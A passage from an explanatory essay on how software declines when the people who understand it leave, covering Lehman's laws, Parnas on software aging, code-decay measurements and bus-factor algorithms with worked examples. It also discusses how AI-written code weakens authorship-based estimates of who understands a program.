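        charge = charge / 2
    return round(charge, 2)
```

A new programmer has several ways to learn about it, and each might turn up something different:

| | Reading the text | Running it | Change history | Someone who was there |
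|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery | Orders of 150 or more go free, even to N4 | An order of 140 plus 10% tax goes free, so the total includes tax | The limit rose from 100 to 150 in 2021 | Nobody thought about N4 when setting the limit |
| Region N4 | Smaller orders to N4 cost 12 extra | About 3% of last year's orders incur the extra charge | It arrived in a change labeled "new carrier rates" | N4 means the islands, and the owner chose a flat fee over the true ferry price |
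| Customer 2071 | This customer pays half | The discount still applies to an order nearly every month | A programmer added it in 2019 with the note "as agreed with sales" | It was an apology for a lost delivery and should have ended after a year |

The newcomer can learn everything the program does by reading and running it. The change history adds dates and, if the programmers wrote useful notes, some hints. But she can't tell from either whether free delivery to the islands is a deliberate policy or an oversight. If it is a policy and she removes it, she will annoy a lot of customers.

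The label "N4" is a small example of the concept assignment problem. No analysis of these nine lines will show that "N4" means a group of islands, though the newcomer might guess it from the carrier's price list, which has a ferry supplement of about the right size. If the author had written "ISLANDS" instead, the newcomer would hardly have needed to ask. Unexplained labels and numbers are just as common in other software, including the files that configure the training of an AI model.

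Some of the information in the last column may also survive elsewhere, such as in a letter to customer 2071 in the sales department's files. The people who were there may have forgotten it or may remember it wrongly.

If the wholesaler starts delivering to N9, a mountain district where the carrier charges extra in winter, N9 will resemble N4 much as the care home resembled the schools in the library program. Only a programmer who knows about the ferry will see that the owner would probably want a flat fee for N9 too.

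### Studies with AI tools

All of these field studies predate coding agents. Newer research shows that developers now put many of their questions to an AI model. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with an agent on real tasks most often requested code, and they asked about the codebase almost as often. *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 real sessions with AI assistants. Developers who wanted to understand an existing system asked mostly about its behavior, its outputs and the logic of its features, and less about what particular code meant. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) draws on the writings of four practitioners and quotes one of them on how well agents trace a path through dozens of files.

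An agent can answer questions about program state and behavior by reading the code and running it, so the failure rates for those questions may well have fallen. It can also search old bug reports and change notes much faster than a person can, but it can't find a reason that nobody recorded.

Developers' writing habits may be changing too. *Programming by Chat* reports that developers have the AI write down plans, explanations and progress, mainly for an AI to use in later sessions. The developers whom LaToza and colleagues interviewed did not have this reason to write things down. A plan written by an AI model may still leave out why a person wanted the feature. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that people were quicker to spot errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated.

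None of this work repeats Ko and colleagues' count of failed searches. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) is the closest in method. Its researchers interviewed 16 developers, observed eight and surveyed 50, but they studied programs that contain instructions to an AI model, not ordinary code that developers investigate with an AI's help.

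### How Naur's three areas fare

The field studies support Naur best on one of the three areas in his account, the reasons for a program's parts. Developers rated rationale as their most serious problem, often failed to find it, and got much of what they knew about the design from one another. However, the studies show only that people had not written this knowledge down, while Naur makes the stronger claim that it ultimately rests on intuition.

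The claim that programmers need to know how code maps to the world rests mainly on an argument by Biggerstaff and colleagues. Field evidence supports it less strongly. The developers Ko and colleagues studied failed to find out what the program was supposed to do in only 15% of searches, but they could ask colleagues, and a team new to the program might do worse.

The studies hardly test the ability to meet a new demand. The closest evidence comes from Ko and colleagues, who found that developers often asked about the implications of a change. The developers looked for an answer 14 times and got one every time, nearly always from a coworker. However, Ko and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right or what became of the decisions based on them. Finding out whether changes fitted a program's design would require following the program for years.

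## Why does software decline once nobody understands it?

Software can age as people's expectations change, even though a program's text doesn't wear out. In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas agreed that a program is a kind of mathematics and that old theorems stay true, but he thought this was irrelevant to whether software ages. The first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on. Nobody would want to use it, because people had come to expect menus and instant responses.

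Unchanged code gets worse in that it fits the world less well as the world changes. Its owners then have to change it, and the changes can do further damage, especially if the programmers who make them don't understand the design.

### Programs that have to keep changing

The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who began studying IBM's programming process in 1968, divided programs into three types, which Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues explain in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (2013). An S-type program has a complete specification and is either correct or not. Knuth's program for printing the first thousand primes is an example, since the list will never change. An E-type program models a human activity or some other part of the real world, as the library program does, so it has to change when that part of the world changes. P-type programs fall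 in between, dealing with problems that people can state exactly but a computer can only solve approximately, such as finding the best move in chess.

It isn't always obvious which type a program belongs to. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues treated glibc, a collection of basic functions that many other programs rely on, as E-type, although its developers write it mostly to meet published standards, which might suggest P-type. They chose E-type because glibc had to keep adapting. The standards and the machines it had to support kept changing, and around 1992 the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system (one whose code anyone may read and modify), became unhappy with how glibc was developing and started maintaining their own version. Most Linux systems went back to the official version only after 1996, when it had adapted to their needs.

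Lehman published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974, based mainly on IBM's operating system OS/360. In 1996 he restated them in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, which lists eight laws, all limited to E-type programs. Three of the eight are relevant here.

According to the law of continuing change, an E-type program that people use becomes less and less satisfactory unless somebody keeps adapting it. The program itself creates some of the need for change, because installing it alters the activity it was built for. Once the library's program sends out reminders, for example, fewer books may come back late, and the council may question whether it still needs fines.

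According to Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. Each change adds connections between parts that were once separate. Lehman thought the program's growth would slow whether or not its owners tidied the code, since untidy code is harder to extend and tidying takes time away from new features.

The law of conservation of familiarity comes closest to Naur's concerns. The version in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) states that everyone involved with a system, including developers, salespeople and users, has to maintain "mastery of its content and behaviour". Growing too fast weakens this mastery, so the average growth per release stays roughly constant. OS/360 grew fairly smoothly for about twenty releases, then grew sharply in one release and became erratic. It later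 split into two systems.

### How well the laws have held up

In *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues list nine main studies that tested the laws on open-source software. The results for these three laws were very different:

| Law | Supported | Not supported | Mixed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Increasing complexity | 1 | 8 | 0 |
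| Conservation of familiarity | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The only study that supported the law of increasing complexity was a qualitative review that supported every law it considered. Most of the other studies measured the size of programs over time. If rising complexity made each change harder, growth should have slowed, but the core of Linux grew faster and faster for years.

Size is only an indirect sign of complexity, since a project can also grow faster because more people join it. Israeli and Feitelson measured complexity more directly in Linux, and Herraiz and colleagues report that average complexity per function fell. The average fell because developers kept adding small, simple functions, so the complicated ones may have been as complex as ever. Lehman's law also has an exception for programs that somebody works to keep simple. Falling complexity therefore doesn't strictly contradict the law,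 and the exception is so broad that it's hard to say what would.

A more serious flaw for our purposes is that the tests of familiarity measured the software's growth rather than how well developers knew it. Israeli and Feitelson found steady growth between major releases of Linux but abrupt changes at those releases. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) also found growth in bursts in open-source projects, with long quiet stretches and others in which a measure of the code's information content doubled within 50 changes and then partly fell back. These results are evidence against constant growth, but they don't show whether the bursts left anyone confused.

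Lehman had studied about five systems, with about twenty data points at best, and he admitted that "a strong intuition" had influenced his choice of the word "law". The word fits continuing change, but increasing complexity seems to be more of a tendency, which some projects avoid.

### Ignorant surgery

Parnas named two causes of software aging. The first is "lack of movement", when the owners don't update the software to meet changing needs. Lehman's first law would lead us to expect decline in this case. The second is "ignorant surgery", when people change the software without understanding its original design.

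Parnas argued that designers usually have a simple concept in mind, and that a programmer who understands it can find the parts of a large program that a change affects. A programmer who doesn't understand it will probably make a change that conflicts with it. Anyone who wants to understand the program then has to know both the original rules and the exceptions the change introduced. After many such changes, neither the designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

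Parnas's account goes further than Naur's, in which a program dies when its team dissolves and the theory is lost. Other people's changes can make the original programmers' theory obsolete even while those programmers still work nearby. The library program's designers would find their theory obsolete if they came back after five years of exceptions like the one for staff fines.

Programs also grow because programmers who are afraid to alter code they don't understand add new code beside it. A change that would once have affected one or two places may then affect many. Errors accumulate too. Parnas wrote that observers had documented systems in which each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error, and that he had heard of products with over 2,000 known faults that nobody had repaired.

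Parnas gave no measurements of how often any of this happens, but he was more hopeful than Naur about treating it. He once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine carefully, and the changes he suggested got the program working again. This looks like a small revival from the program text, which would count against the strong claim, but Parnas didn't say how large the program was, whether the student had any contact with the author, or whether anyone went on to extend it.

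### Measuring decay in a telephone system

*Does Code Decay?* (2001), by Eick, Graves and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements. It uses fifteen years of change records for the software that ran a telephone switch, the equipment that connects calls. The software had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The main analyses covered one subsystem with around 100 modules, 2,500 files and about 27,000 recorded changes.

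Eick and colleagues defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, as judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Because some code does an inherently complicated job, it is hard to know how difficult a change should be, so they looked for several symptoms of decay.

In a well-organized program, a programmer can make most changes in one place. One symptom of decline was that more changes touched more than one file, rising from fewer than 2% in 1989 to more than 5% in 1996. Some of this increase may reflect the growth of the subsystem.

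Eick and colleagues also tested whether the modules remained independent. They drew a map that placed two modules close together if developers often changed them at the same time. In 1988 the map showed two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between them, relative to how spread out each cluster was, fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996. The separation did break down, but almost all of the measured fall happened in one year, which looks more like the effect of some particular new demand than of slow decay.

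They also reported a model for predicting which modules would have the most faults over the next two years, from a companion study by Graves, Karr and colleagues, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*. It gives each module a score by adding up its past changes:

```
score = sum of  e^(−0.75 × years since the change) × log(lines added + lines deleted)
```

The first factor cuts a change's weight to a little less than half each year, so after three years the change contributes about a tenth of what it did at first. The modules most at risk are therefore those with many large, recent changes. Adding a module's size or complexity did not improve the predictions. In a simpler model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults.

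These results support Parnas's idea that changes do the damage, but they don't separate changes made by people who understand the code from changes made by people who don't. Even a programmer who understands a module perfectly will make some mistakes in a large change. The number of developers who had worked on a module made no difference to its faults, which is a little surprising if unfamiliarity is the main problem. Eick and colleagues suggested that strict programming standards might have hidden the effect. The comparison is also harder to interpret because, during the period, one organization working on the system stopped assigning developers particular modules and instead assigned them features, which they implemented wherever necessary.

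The researchers had working hours for only 54 features, such as call waiting. Features that involved more files took more effort, and the full model explained 38% of the variation in effort. They called this evidence suggestive rather than definitive.

Eick and colleagues concluded that the code had decayed, but not dramatically or everywhere. The developers could still add new features after fifteen years. The researchers listed high turnover and newcomers' lack of knowledge among the factors that make decay more likely, but the change records didn't readily show turnover, so these analyses didn't test its effect.

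### From evolution to servicing

Bennett and Rajlich, in *Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2000), put knowledge at the center of their account. They divide a program's life into five stages:

1. **Initial development.** The team builds a first working version. It also produces an architecture (the program's overall structure), which usually lasts for the rest of the program's life, and it learns about the users, the business and the design's strengths and weaknesses.
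2. **Evolution.** The team makes large changes as users' needs develop and everyone learns from experience. It can do this without damaging the architecture because it still understands it. The owner has to keep the senior designers, and can't easily hand the work to an outside company unless the team moves too.
3. **Servicing.** Programmers make only small changes, such as patches and "wrappers", which are layers of new code around old code that they leave alone. Each programmer typically knows only part of the system.
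4. **Phase-out.** Nobody repairs the program any longer, though it may still be in use, and users work around its known faults.
5. **Close-down.** The owner switches the program off and directs users to a replacement.

A program can keep evolving only while it has both a coherent architecture and a team that understands it. Losing either makes the other harder to keep, because a less coherent architecture takes more knowledge to change safely, and programmers with less knowledge do more damage to it. Suppose the designer of the library's table leaves, and her successor writes the staff exception into the code for fines. To change fines safely, a programmer now has to know about both the table and the exception. The next programmer knows only about the table and adds a conflicting rule somewhere else, which makes the program even harder to change.

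Bennett and Rajlich wrote that the loss of key people very often starts a program's decline from evolution to servicing. They knew of no real project that had reversed this decline, and considered it irreversible for practical purposes. They thought tools that recover a program's design from its code were not enough, because the people's expertise had also been lost.

The stages are useful because they replace Naur's division between living and dead programs with something more gradual. A program in servicing may have lost most of its theory, but its programmers can still fix a wrong date or update a tax rate. However, the paper gives little evidence of how common this decline is. In a longer account, *Software evolution and the staged model of the software lifecycle* (2002), Bennett, Rajlich and Wilde explain that program comprehension influenced the model and their view of research more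 than anything else. The importance of knowledge is therefore partly an assumption of the model, though they also support it with case studies.

A program's decline may also cause the loss of knowledge. Bennett and Rajlich note that a program in servicing is usually no longer a core product. If a company earns less from an old program, it may move its best people, and their knowledge, to a newer one. Companies that sell packaged software often put old versions into servicing on purpose while they develop the next version, even though the people who understand the old version may still work there.

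The lack of known recoveries as of 2000 is only weak evidence that recovery is impossible. Owners who can afford to restore an old program may prefer to replace it, and some open-source projects have since recovered after losing their main developers.

### Two definitions of legacy code

Bennett and Rajlich define legacy software as software in the servicing stage. They also quote an older definition, software that is vital to an organization "but we don't know what to do with it". Both definitions concern the state of the people as well as the code. The programmer Michael Feathers instead defines legacy code as code without tests in his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004).

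The definitions can conflict in both directions. For Feathers, a program written last week without tests is legacy code, even if its author can explain every line. A thirty-year-old payroll program with thousands of tests is not, even if everyone who knew why it handles pensions the way it does has retired. Bennett and Rajlich would count only the payroll program as legacy, provided that the new program has a sound structure and the old one now gets only patches.

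Feathers's definition is more practical in some ways. Anyone can check whether a program has tests, and programmers who never met the authors can add tests that record what the code does now. If they later break something, a test will probably fail. This removes much of the fear that leads people to pile new code on top of old.

But tests protect a program's behavior, not its design, so both patches for staff fines would pass them. A new team also can't learn from tests whether the current behavior is intended. If a test checks that the wholesaler's customer 2071 pays half price for delivery, it will preserve that discount long after it should have ended. I would therefore call code legacy code when its maintainers find it hard to change safely. Missing tests and missing understanding are two possible reasons.

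### Deadlines and neglect

Programs can also decline while their authors are still in charge and still understand them. Parnas put much of the blame on managers and programmers who think only about the next deadline. They skip design work that would make later changes easier, and neglect documentation because it won't speed up the next release. Eick and colleagues also list time pressure as a cause of decay. Developers of the telephone system sometimes described their own changes as "kludges", meaning they knew a cleaner way but didn't take it.

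Sometimes software declines through nobody's fault. The telephone system's original designers built many parts of it on the assumption that a customer's phone stays in one location. Supporting mobile phones later meant going against that design, however well the programmers understood it.

A 1988 dissertation by Pirzada, described by Herraiz and colleagues, also points to commercial pressure as a cause of decline. It compared versions of the Unix operating system from research, academic and commercial groups. Only the commercial versions' growth slowed in the way Lehman's laws predict, while the academic ones grew faster and faster. Pirzada concluded that commercial pressure makes a program's structure more likely to deteriorate. The groups differed in other ways too, so this isn't conclusive.

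Many large open-source projects have grown at an accelerating rate even though contributors come and go all the time. This would be odd if turnover alone ruined programs, but a project can have high turnover and still keep the few people who understand it best. Linus Torvalds, for example, continued to lead Linux while thousands of others contributed. Koch examined 8,621 open-source projects and found accelerating growth in about 40% of them. According to Herraiz and colleagues, these were usually large projects in which a few people did a disproportionate share of the work. Naur would roughly expect this, since those few people could preserve the theory.

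Deadlines and lost understanding also make each other worse. Every shortcut gives the authors one more exception to remember, and every explanation they don't have time to write will be missing when they leave. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare changes made to the same program, under similar deadlines, by people who understood it and people who didn't, which none of these studies did.

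What an owner should do about a program in decline depends on whether its authors are still there. If they are, and have only been rushed, six months without deadline pressure may be enough for them to clean it up, because they already know what the design was supposed to be. A new team would have to spend a good part of those six months working out the intended design, and might remove something that was there for a reason.

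## How is a project's dependence on a few people measured?

A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from asking what would happen if a bus hit them. In many papers the term is "truck factor" instead.

People worried about projects depending on a few people long before anyone tried to calculate that dependence. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted an imaginary death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, on the programming language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

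A manager can ask the team who knows what, but this is slow for a large project and impractical for comparing hundreds of projects. Researchers therefore estimate the bus factor from a project's change history, which shows who changed each file and when.

### Scoring authors and removing them

The best-known algorithm comes from Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. It first lists the project's source files, leaving out documentation and code copied from elsewhere, and merges the different names and email addresses that one person may have used. It then gives each developer a score for each file, called the degree of authorship:

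```
score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)
```

- **FA** (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- **DL** (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer has made to the file.
- **AC** (acceptances) is the number of changes that everyone else has made to it.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. The first change by a colleague lowers the score by 0.22, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.03.

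The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file counts for as much as nearly seven later changes.

To identify a file's authors, the algorithm divides each developer's score by the highest score for that file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. Avelino and colleagues chose these cutoffs after inspecting 120 files from six projects. They use "author" to mean someone who can maintain the file from now on, and a file can have more than one.

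The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor. The cutoff of half is an assumption about when a project gets into trouble, but *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) tested cutoffs from 10% to 100% and found that half agreed best with what developers said.

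### A worked example

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara wrote the library's program, and that it consists of six files. The table counts the changes after each file's creation:

| File | Created by | Later changes | Scores | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Ana | Ana 8, Ben 1 | Ana 5.48, Ben 2.75 | Ana |
| Fines | Ana | Ana 4, Ben 6 | Ana 4.42, Ben 3.76 | Ana, Ben |
| Cards | Ana | Ana 2 | Ana 4.72 | Ana |
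| Search | Ana | Cara 9 | Cara 4.77, Ana 3.65 | Cara, Ana |
| Reminders | Ben | Ben 5, Cara 2 | Ben 4.86, Cara 3.05 | Ben |
| Reports | Cara | Cara 3 | Cara 4.88 | Cara |

Take the file for fines. Ana created it and changed it four more times, while Ben changed it six times:

```
Ana: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 4 − 0.321 × ln(1 + 6) = 4.42
Ben: 3.293 + 0     + 0.164 × 6 − 0.321 × ln(1 + 4) = 3.76
```

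Ben's score is 85% of Ana's and above 3.293, so both are authors.

Ana is an author of four files, and Ben and Cara of two each. The algorithm removes Ana first. Loans and cards now have no author, but the other four files still do, so it continues. Ben and Cara are tied, so it removes whichever name it finds first. If it removes Ben, only search and reports have an author. That is fewer than half of the six files, so the bus factor is two. Removing Cara instead would also give two, but would identify her rather than Ben as indispensable.

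The search file shows a weakness of the formula. Ana created the file and never touched it again, while Cara made all nine later changes, yet the formula still counts Ana as someone who could maintain it. She would lose that status only after Cara's tenth change.

### What the algorithm found, and whether developers agreed

Avelino and colleagues applied the algorithm to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The bus factor was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57, not counting the code for particular hardware devices.

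The results can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a bus factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes and two when they left them out. Outsiders had contributed most of the recipes.

The researchers then asked the projects' developers about the results, and got usable answers from 62 projects:

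| Question | Agreed | Partly agreed | Disagreed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the main developers? | 31 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Would losing them put the project in trouble? | 24 | 6 | 27 | 5 |

The algorithm was fairly good at finding the main developers but much worse at predicting trouble. Most developers who disagreed with its list of names said that someone else had since taken over, as Cara did with the search file. In 27 projects the developers didn't expect trouble, and in 21 of those they said this was because other people could step in. This is partly optimism, since few of them had tried it. Two projects had lost their only key author and carried on, while a third, PocketHub, had become almost inactive.

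When asked what would soften the loss of a key person, developers mentioned documentation 36 times, an active community 15 times, and automatic tests 10 times. Naur would have expected the community to come first. But these answers were opinions, and other developers have admitted that they rarely write down the reasons for their code.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the algorithm against the bus factors that developers gave for 35 projects. It matched them exactly for 71% of the projects, including all 20 with a bus factor of one, but for only four of the 13 with a bus factor between two and five. The test also favored the algorithm, because 20 of the 35 projects were included after their developers had agreed with its answer.

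One of the projects it failed on was Symfony, a toolkit for building websites. Symfony's developers considered one person key even though he ranked only 22nd by number of commits (recorded sets of changes). He was known for drawing others into discussions of proposed changes, which a count of his own changes doesn't measure.

### Counting nearly every public project

*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, July 2026) calculated a bus factor for 189.9 million public projects. About 96% of them depended on one person.

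This is much higher than Avelino and colleagues' 34%, largely because Mockus's census includes projects of any size. The median developer in it had made only five commits. In 84% of the projects, only one person had ever committed anything, so the bus factor could not have been more than one. Presumably many of these are exercises or abandoned experiments that nobody else relies on.

Mockus's definition also lowers the bus factor, because it counts only the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. If one person made 51% of the commits and a colleague made the other 49%, the bus factor is one, even if the colleague knows the program just as well. Among projects with more than one committer, about 78% still have a bus factor of one by this definition.

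Mockus mainly wanted to identify which names and email addresses belong to the same person. Before this matching, 90% of projects seemed to depend on one person. Afterwards, another 12 million projects that had seemed to have two or more key people turned out to have one, often because the same developer had used several addresses. The matching isn't perfect, but skipping it makes projects look less dependent on a few people than they are.

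Concentration also occurs in large projects. In *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026) applied a similar definition, based on lines of code, to the parts of 80 large open-source projects. In most of the long-lived projects, more than 80% of the parts each had a single contributor who had written at least half the code. A project with hundreds of contributors may therefore still depend on one person when a particular part breaks.

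### Knowledge at risk

A bus factor doesn't measure how likely the key people are to leave, or how much a project loses in an ordinary year. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues tried to measure both with methods that banks use to estimate how much money they could lose. They studied Google's Chrome browser and a system belonging to the telecommunications company Avaya.

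Nassif and Robillard repeated the work on eight open-source projects in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*. They use the change history to find who last modified each line of code. A line counts as abandoned if that person has left, and a file counts as abandoned if at least 90% of its lines are. They count the files that become abandoned each quarter, then use these counts to calculate two figures for bad quarters. "Knowledge at risk" is the loss that a project reaches or exceeds in only 5% of quarters, and "expected shortfall" is the average loss in those worst 5%.

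| Files abandoned per quarter | Median | Mean | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya | 130 | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chrome | 132 | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| GIMP | 0 | 6 | 25 | 65 |

In Nassif and Robillard's figures, the image editor GIMP lost nothing in at least half of all quarters, but in its worst quarters it lost about eleven times the average. A manager who planned for the average loss would be badly unprepared for such a quarter.

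The figures for the worst cases are rough. Rigby and colleagues had eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome, so the worst 5% amounted to less than one quarter. They estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to the observed losses. Nassif and Robillard had 68 quarters for GIMP but fewer than 30 for each of the other projects. Across their eight projects, the expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the mean, which supports the general pattern but not any particular multiple.

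Rigby and colleagues also simulated departures. For each past quarter, they picked developers at random to leave, matching the actual number of departures and the mix of core and occasional developers. The simulated losses were usually larger than the real ones. Nassif and Robillard found the same in every project they studied except Linux, probably because the people who have written the most code are less inclined to leave.

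In another simulation, Rigby and colleagues removed random groups of 1 to 200 developers, a thousand times for each group size. They concluded that simple bus-factor estimates exaggerate the potential loss. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Rigby's team objected that such estimates can involve hundreds of people leaving a large project at once, which might happen if Google stopped funding Chrome but is otherwise unlikely. They suggested calling the measure the "Airplane Factor". The objection is much weaker for a project with one key person, because that person can leave by taking another job.

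When developers left, their files mostly went to experienced colleagues. Rigby and colleagues found in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, quoted in a review by Wilson (2021), that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had been there for at least a year. At Chrome the figure was 54%, and newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16% of files. Rigby and colleagues also built a tool that suggested successors based on who had worked on related files. Its suggestions matched the actual successor 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and they estimated that having successors could cut the expected loss by up to 15%.

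### Does writing code mean understanding it?

All of these measures assume that people understand the code they wrote, or at least the code they were the last to change. Before AI models could write code, this assumption was reasonable but not very accurate.

People forget their own code. One developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues that even the original author of old enough code has to "approach it with essentially fresh eyes". But *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) describes a survey that found a fairly strong link between how often developers had returned to a file and how well they knew it. This gives some support to counting changes, provided the count allows for time, which the degree-of-authorship formula doesn't do.

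People can also understand code they never wrote. Nassif and Robillard mention reviewers, who check other people's changes, and documentation specialists. Pilone and colleagues similarly distinguish the concentration of authorship from the concentration of knowledge, and cite a method by Jabrayilzade and others that also considers code reviews and time spent in meetings about changes. Wilson doubted that changes to files capture who knows what, but had no better measure.

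More elaborate measures of authorship don't seem to help much. *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022) reports an earlier comparison in which three ways of finding a file's maintainers did about equally well: counting commits, checking who last changed each line, and calculating the degree of authorship. We would expect this if their errors come mainly from measuring who wrote the code rather than who understands it, as all three do.

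### When an AI model writes the code

AI models widen this gap because a developer can now add a thousand lines to a project without thinking any of them through. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) estimated how much this could change the measures. They searched GitHub for files containing links to ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in each conversation with the code the developer had added alongside the link. On average, developers had copied 39% of the code exactly.

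Cury and Avelino then took 24 well-known projects and supposed that their developers had used ChatGPT to the same extent. They used a newer score, which depends partly on how many lines a developer has added to a file, and subtracted 39% of those lines in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and then 50% of each developer's files. This gave 120 bus factors, of which 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two people.

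The developers' scores hardly changed. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of lines, so removing 39% of a large contribution lowers the score by only about 0.11, compared with an average score of 2.8. The bus factor is more sensitive because it depends on who is just above or below the cutoff for being an expert, but most of the changes were still modest. At the highest level of copying, the bus factor fell from 68 to 60 for React Native, a toolkit for phone apps, and stayed at two for Vue, a web toolkit.

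The choice of method matters far more than this. Cury and Avelino's version gave the web toolkit Rails a bus factor of 455 before they removed anything, whereas Avelino and colleagues had put it at nine. The project had grown in the meantime, but it's unlikely to have had fifty times as many indispensable people.

The simulation also assumes, without testing it, that developers gain no understanding from code they copy. It shows how the bus factor would change if someone corrected it for AI-written code. In practice, the change history usually credits that code to the developer, so the bus factor doesn't change. Suppose Ben had an AI agent write all his changes to the library's program and approved them without reading them. The algorithm would still report a bus factor of two. But if Ana left, nobody would understand loans, fines, cards or reminders, so the true figure would be one.

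In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that cases like Ben's invalidate the whole family of measures. In Wheeler's account, authorship used to be evidence of understanding because a person generally had to write the code that went into a project, and writing it forced that person to build a theory of it in Naur's sense. When an agent writes the code and a person merely accepts it, the record looks the same whether that person understands the code completely, partly or not at all. Wheeler adds that no adjustment, such as ignoring lines written by agents or giving less weight to changes that people approved too quickly to have read, can repair the measures, because the record doesn't contain the information about who understands the code.

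Wheeler is right that a bus factor calculated from Ben's changes would be misleading, but the paper doesn't show enough to justify the word "invalid". Developers could always write code they understood little of. A statistical measure needs only a reasonable correlation between authorship and understanding, and Wheeler presents no data showing that the correlation has disappeared. The paper's evidence concerns other matters, such as how hard it has become to measure whether AI speeds developers up.

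Some evidence also suggests that people keep working on code that agents produce. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that humans authored 83.2% of the commits to them. If that is typical, a file's later history may still show who has worked on it. But *AgenTag* (2026) warns that the account that submits a change no longer reliably shows whether a person or an agent wrote it, so some of those human commits may also have been an agent's work. The paper offers a way to identify the agent from its habits, which would help correct the record of who wrote the code but wouldn't show whether anyone had read it.

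Records of who read the code might measure this dependence better than records of who wrote it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 33 students who built software with AI agents and then rated how far they felt the code was theirs. Their ratings correlated moderately (0.43) with how much of the agent's code they said they had read, and hardly at all (0.12) with their share of the team's commits. The study was small, and feeling that code is yours is not the same as understanding it. But the result suggests that Wheeler dismisses records of review too quickly, since they are evidence of reading.

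Wheeler proposes measuring understanding directly. A developer who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do in new situations, find where a change belongs, tell essential from accidental behavior, and reconstruct the reasons for a design. Wheeler predicts that AI-written systems with a high bus factor, but developers who understand little of the code, will take longer to repair when something unexpected goes wrong. Nobody can test this yet, because existing tests of understanding cover only one person and a small piece of code. The library's three programmers could check informally by asking Ben to explain how reminders work before Ana hands in her notice. No comparable method exists for a project with thousands of contributors.

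## What happens when the people who know a program leave?

A low bus factor predicts that a project will be in trouble if a few particular people leave. In thousands of projects those people have since left, so researchers can see what happened next. Other researchers have studied ordinary staff changes in companies, where somebody nearly always takes over and the main question is how much slower they are than their predecessor.

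### Losing every key developer

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, started with the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages. They removed projects with short or incomplete histories and a few that weren't really software, which left 1,932. They estimated each project's key developers once a year with the algorithm that removes authors until most files have no author left. They counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one.

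By this standard, 315 projects (16%) lost all their key developers at least once. Two-thirds of these losses happened in projects with only one key developer, and 59% happened in the first two years of development. Larger teams could lose all their key developers too. The Point Cloud Library, a large collection of code for handling 3D scans, had six, and all of them had stopped contributing by June 2015.

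Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that they gained at least one new key developer after their last such loss. Of these, 86% gained just one, in most cases within a year. Work on the other 187 continued, with a median of 126 further commits compared with 505 for the survivors, but none of their later contributors became an author of enough files to count as a key developer.

Some of the developers counted as lost had only taken a long break. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone after a year without commits, but they found that 18% of key developers had at some point stopped committing for more than a year and then returned. A shorter cutoff would have misjudged many more, and even a two-year cutoff would have misjudged 5%.

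### Who took over, and why

People who already knew the code rescued orphaned programs more often than newcomers did. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the loss. In 41% they were all newcomers, and the remaining 7% had some of each.

Avelino and colleagues wrote to the new key developers and received 33 replies, though not everyone answered every question. The table gives some of the most common answers:

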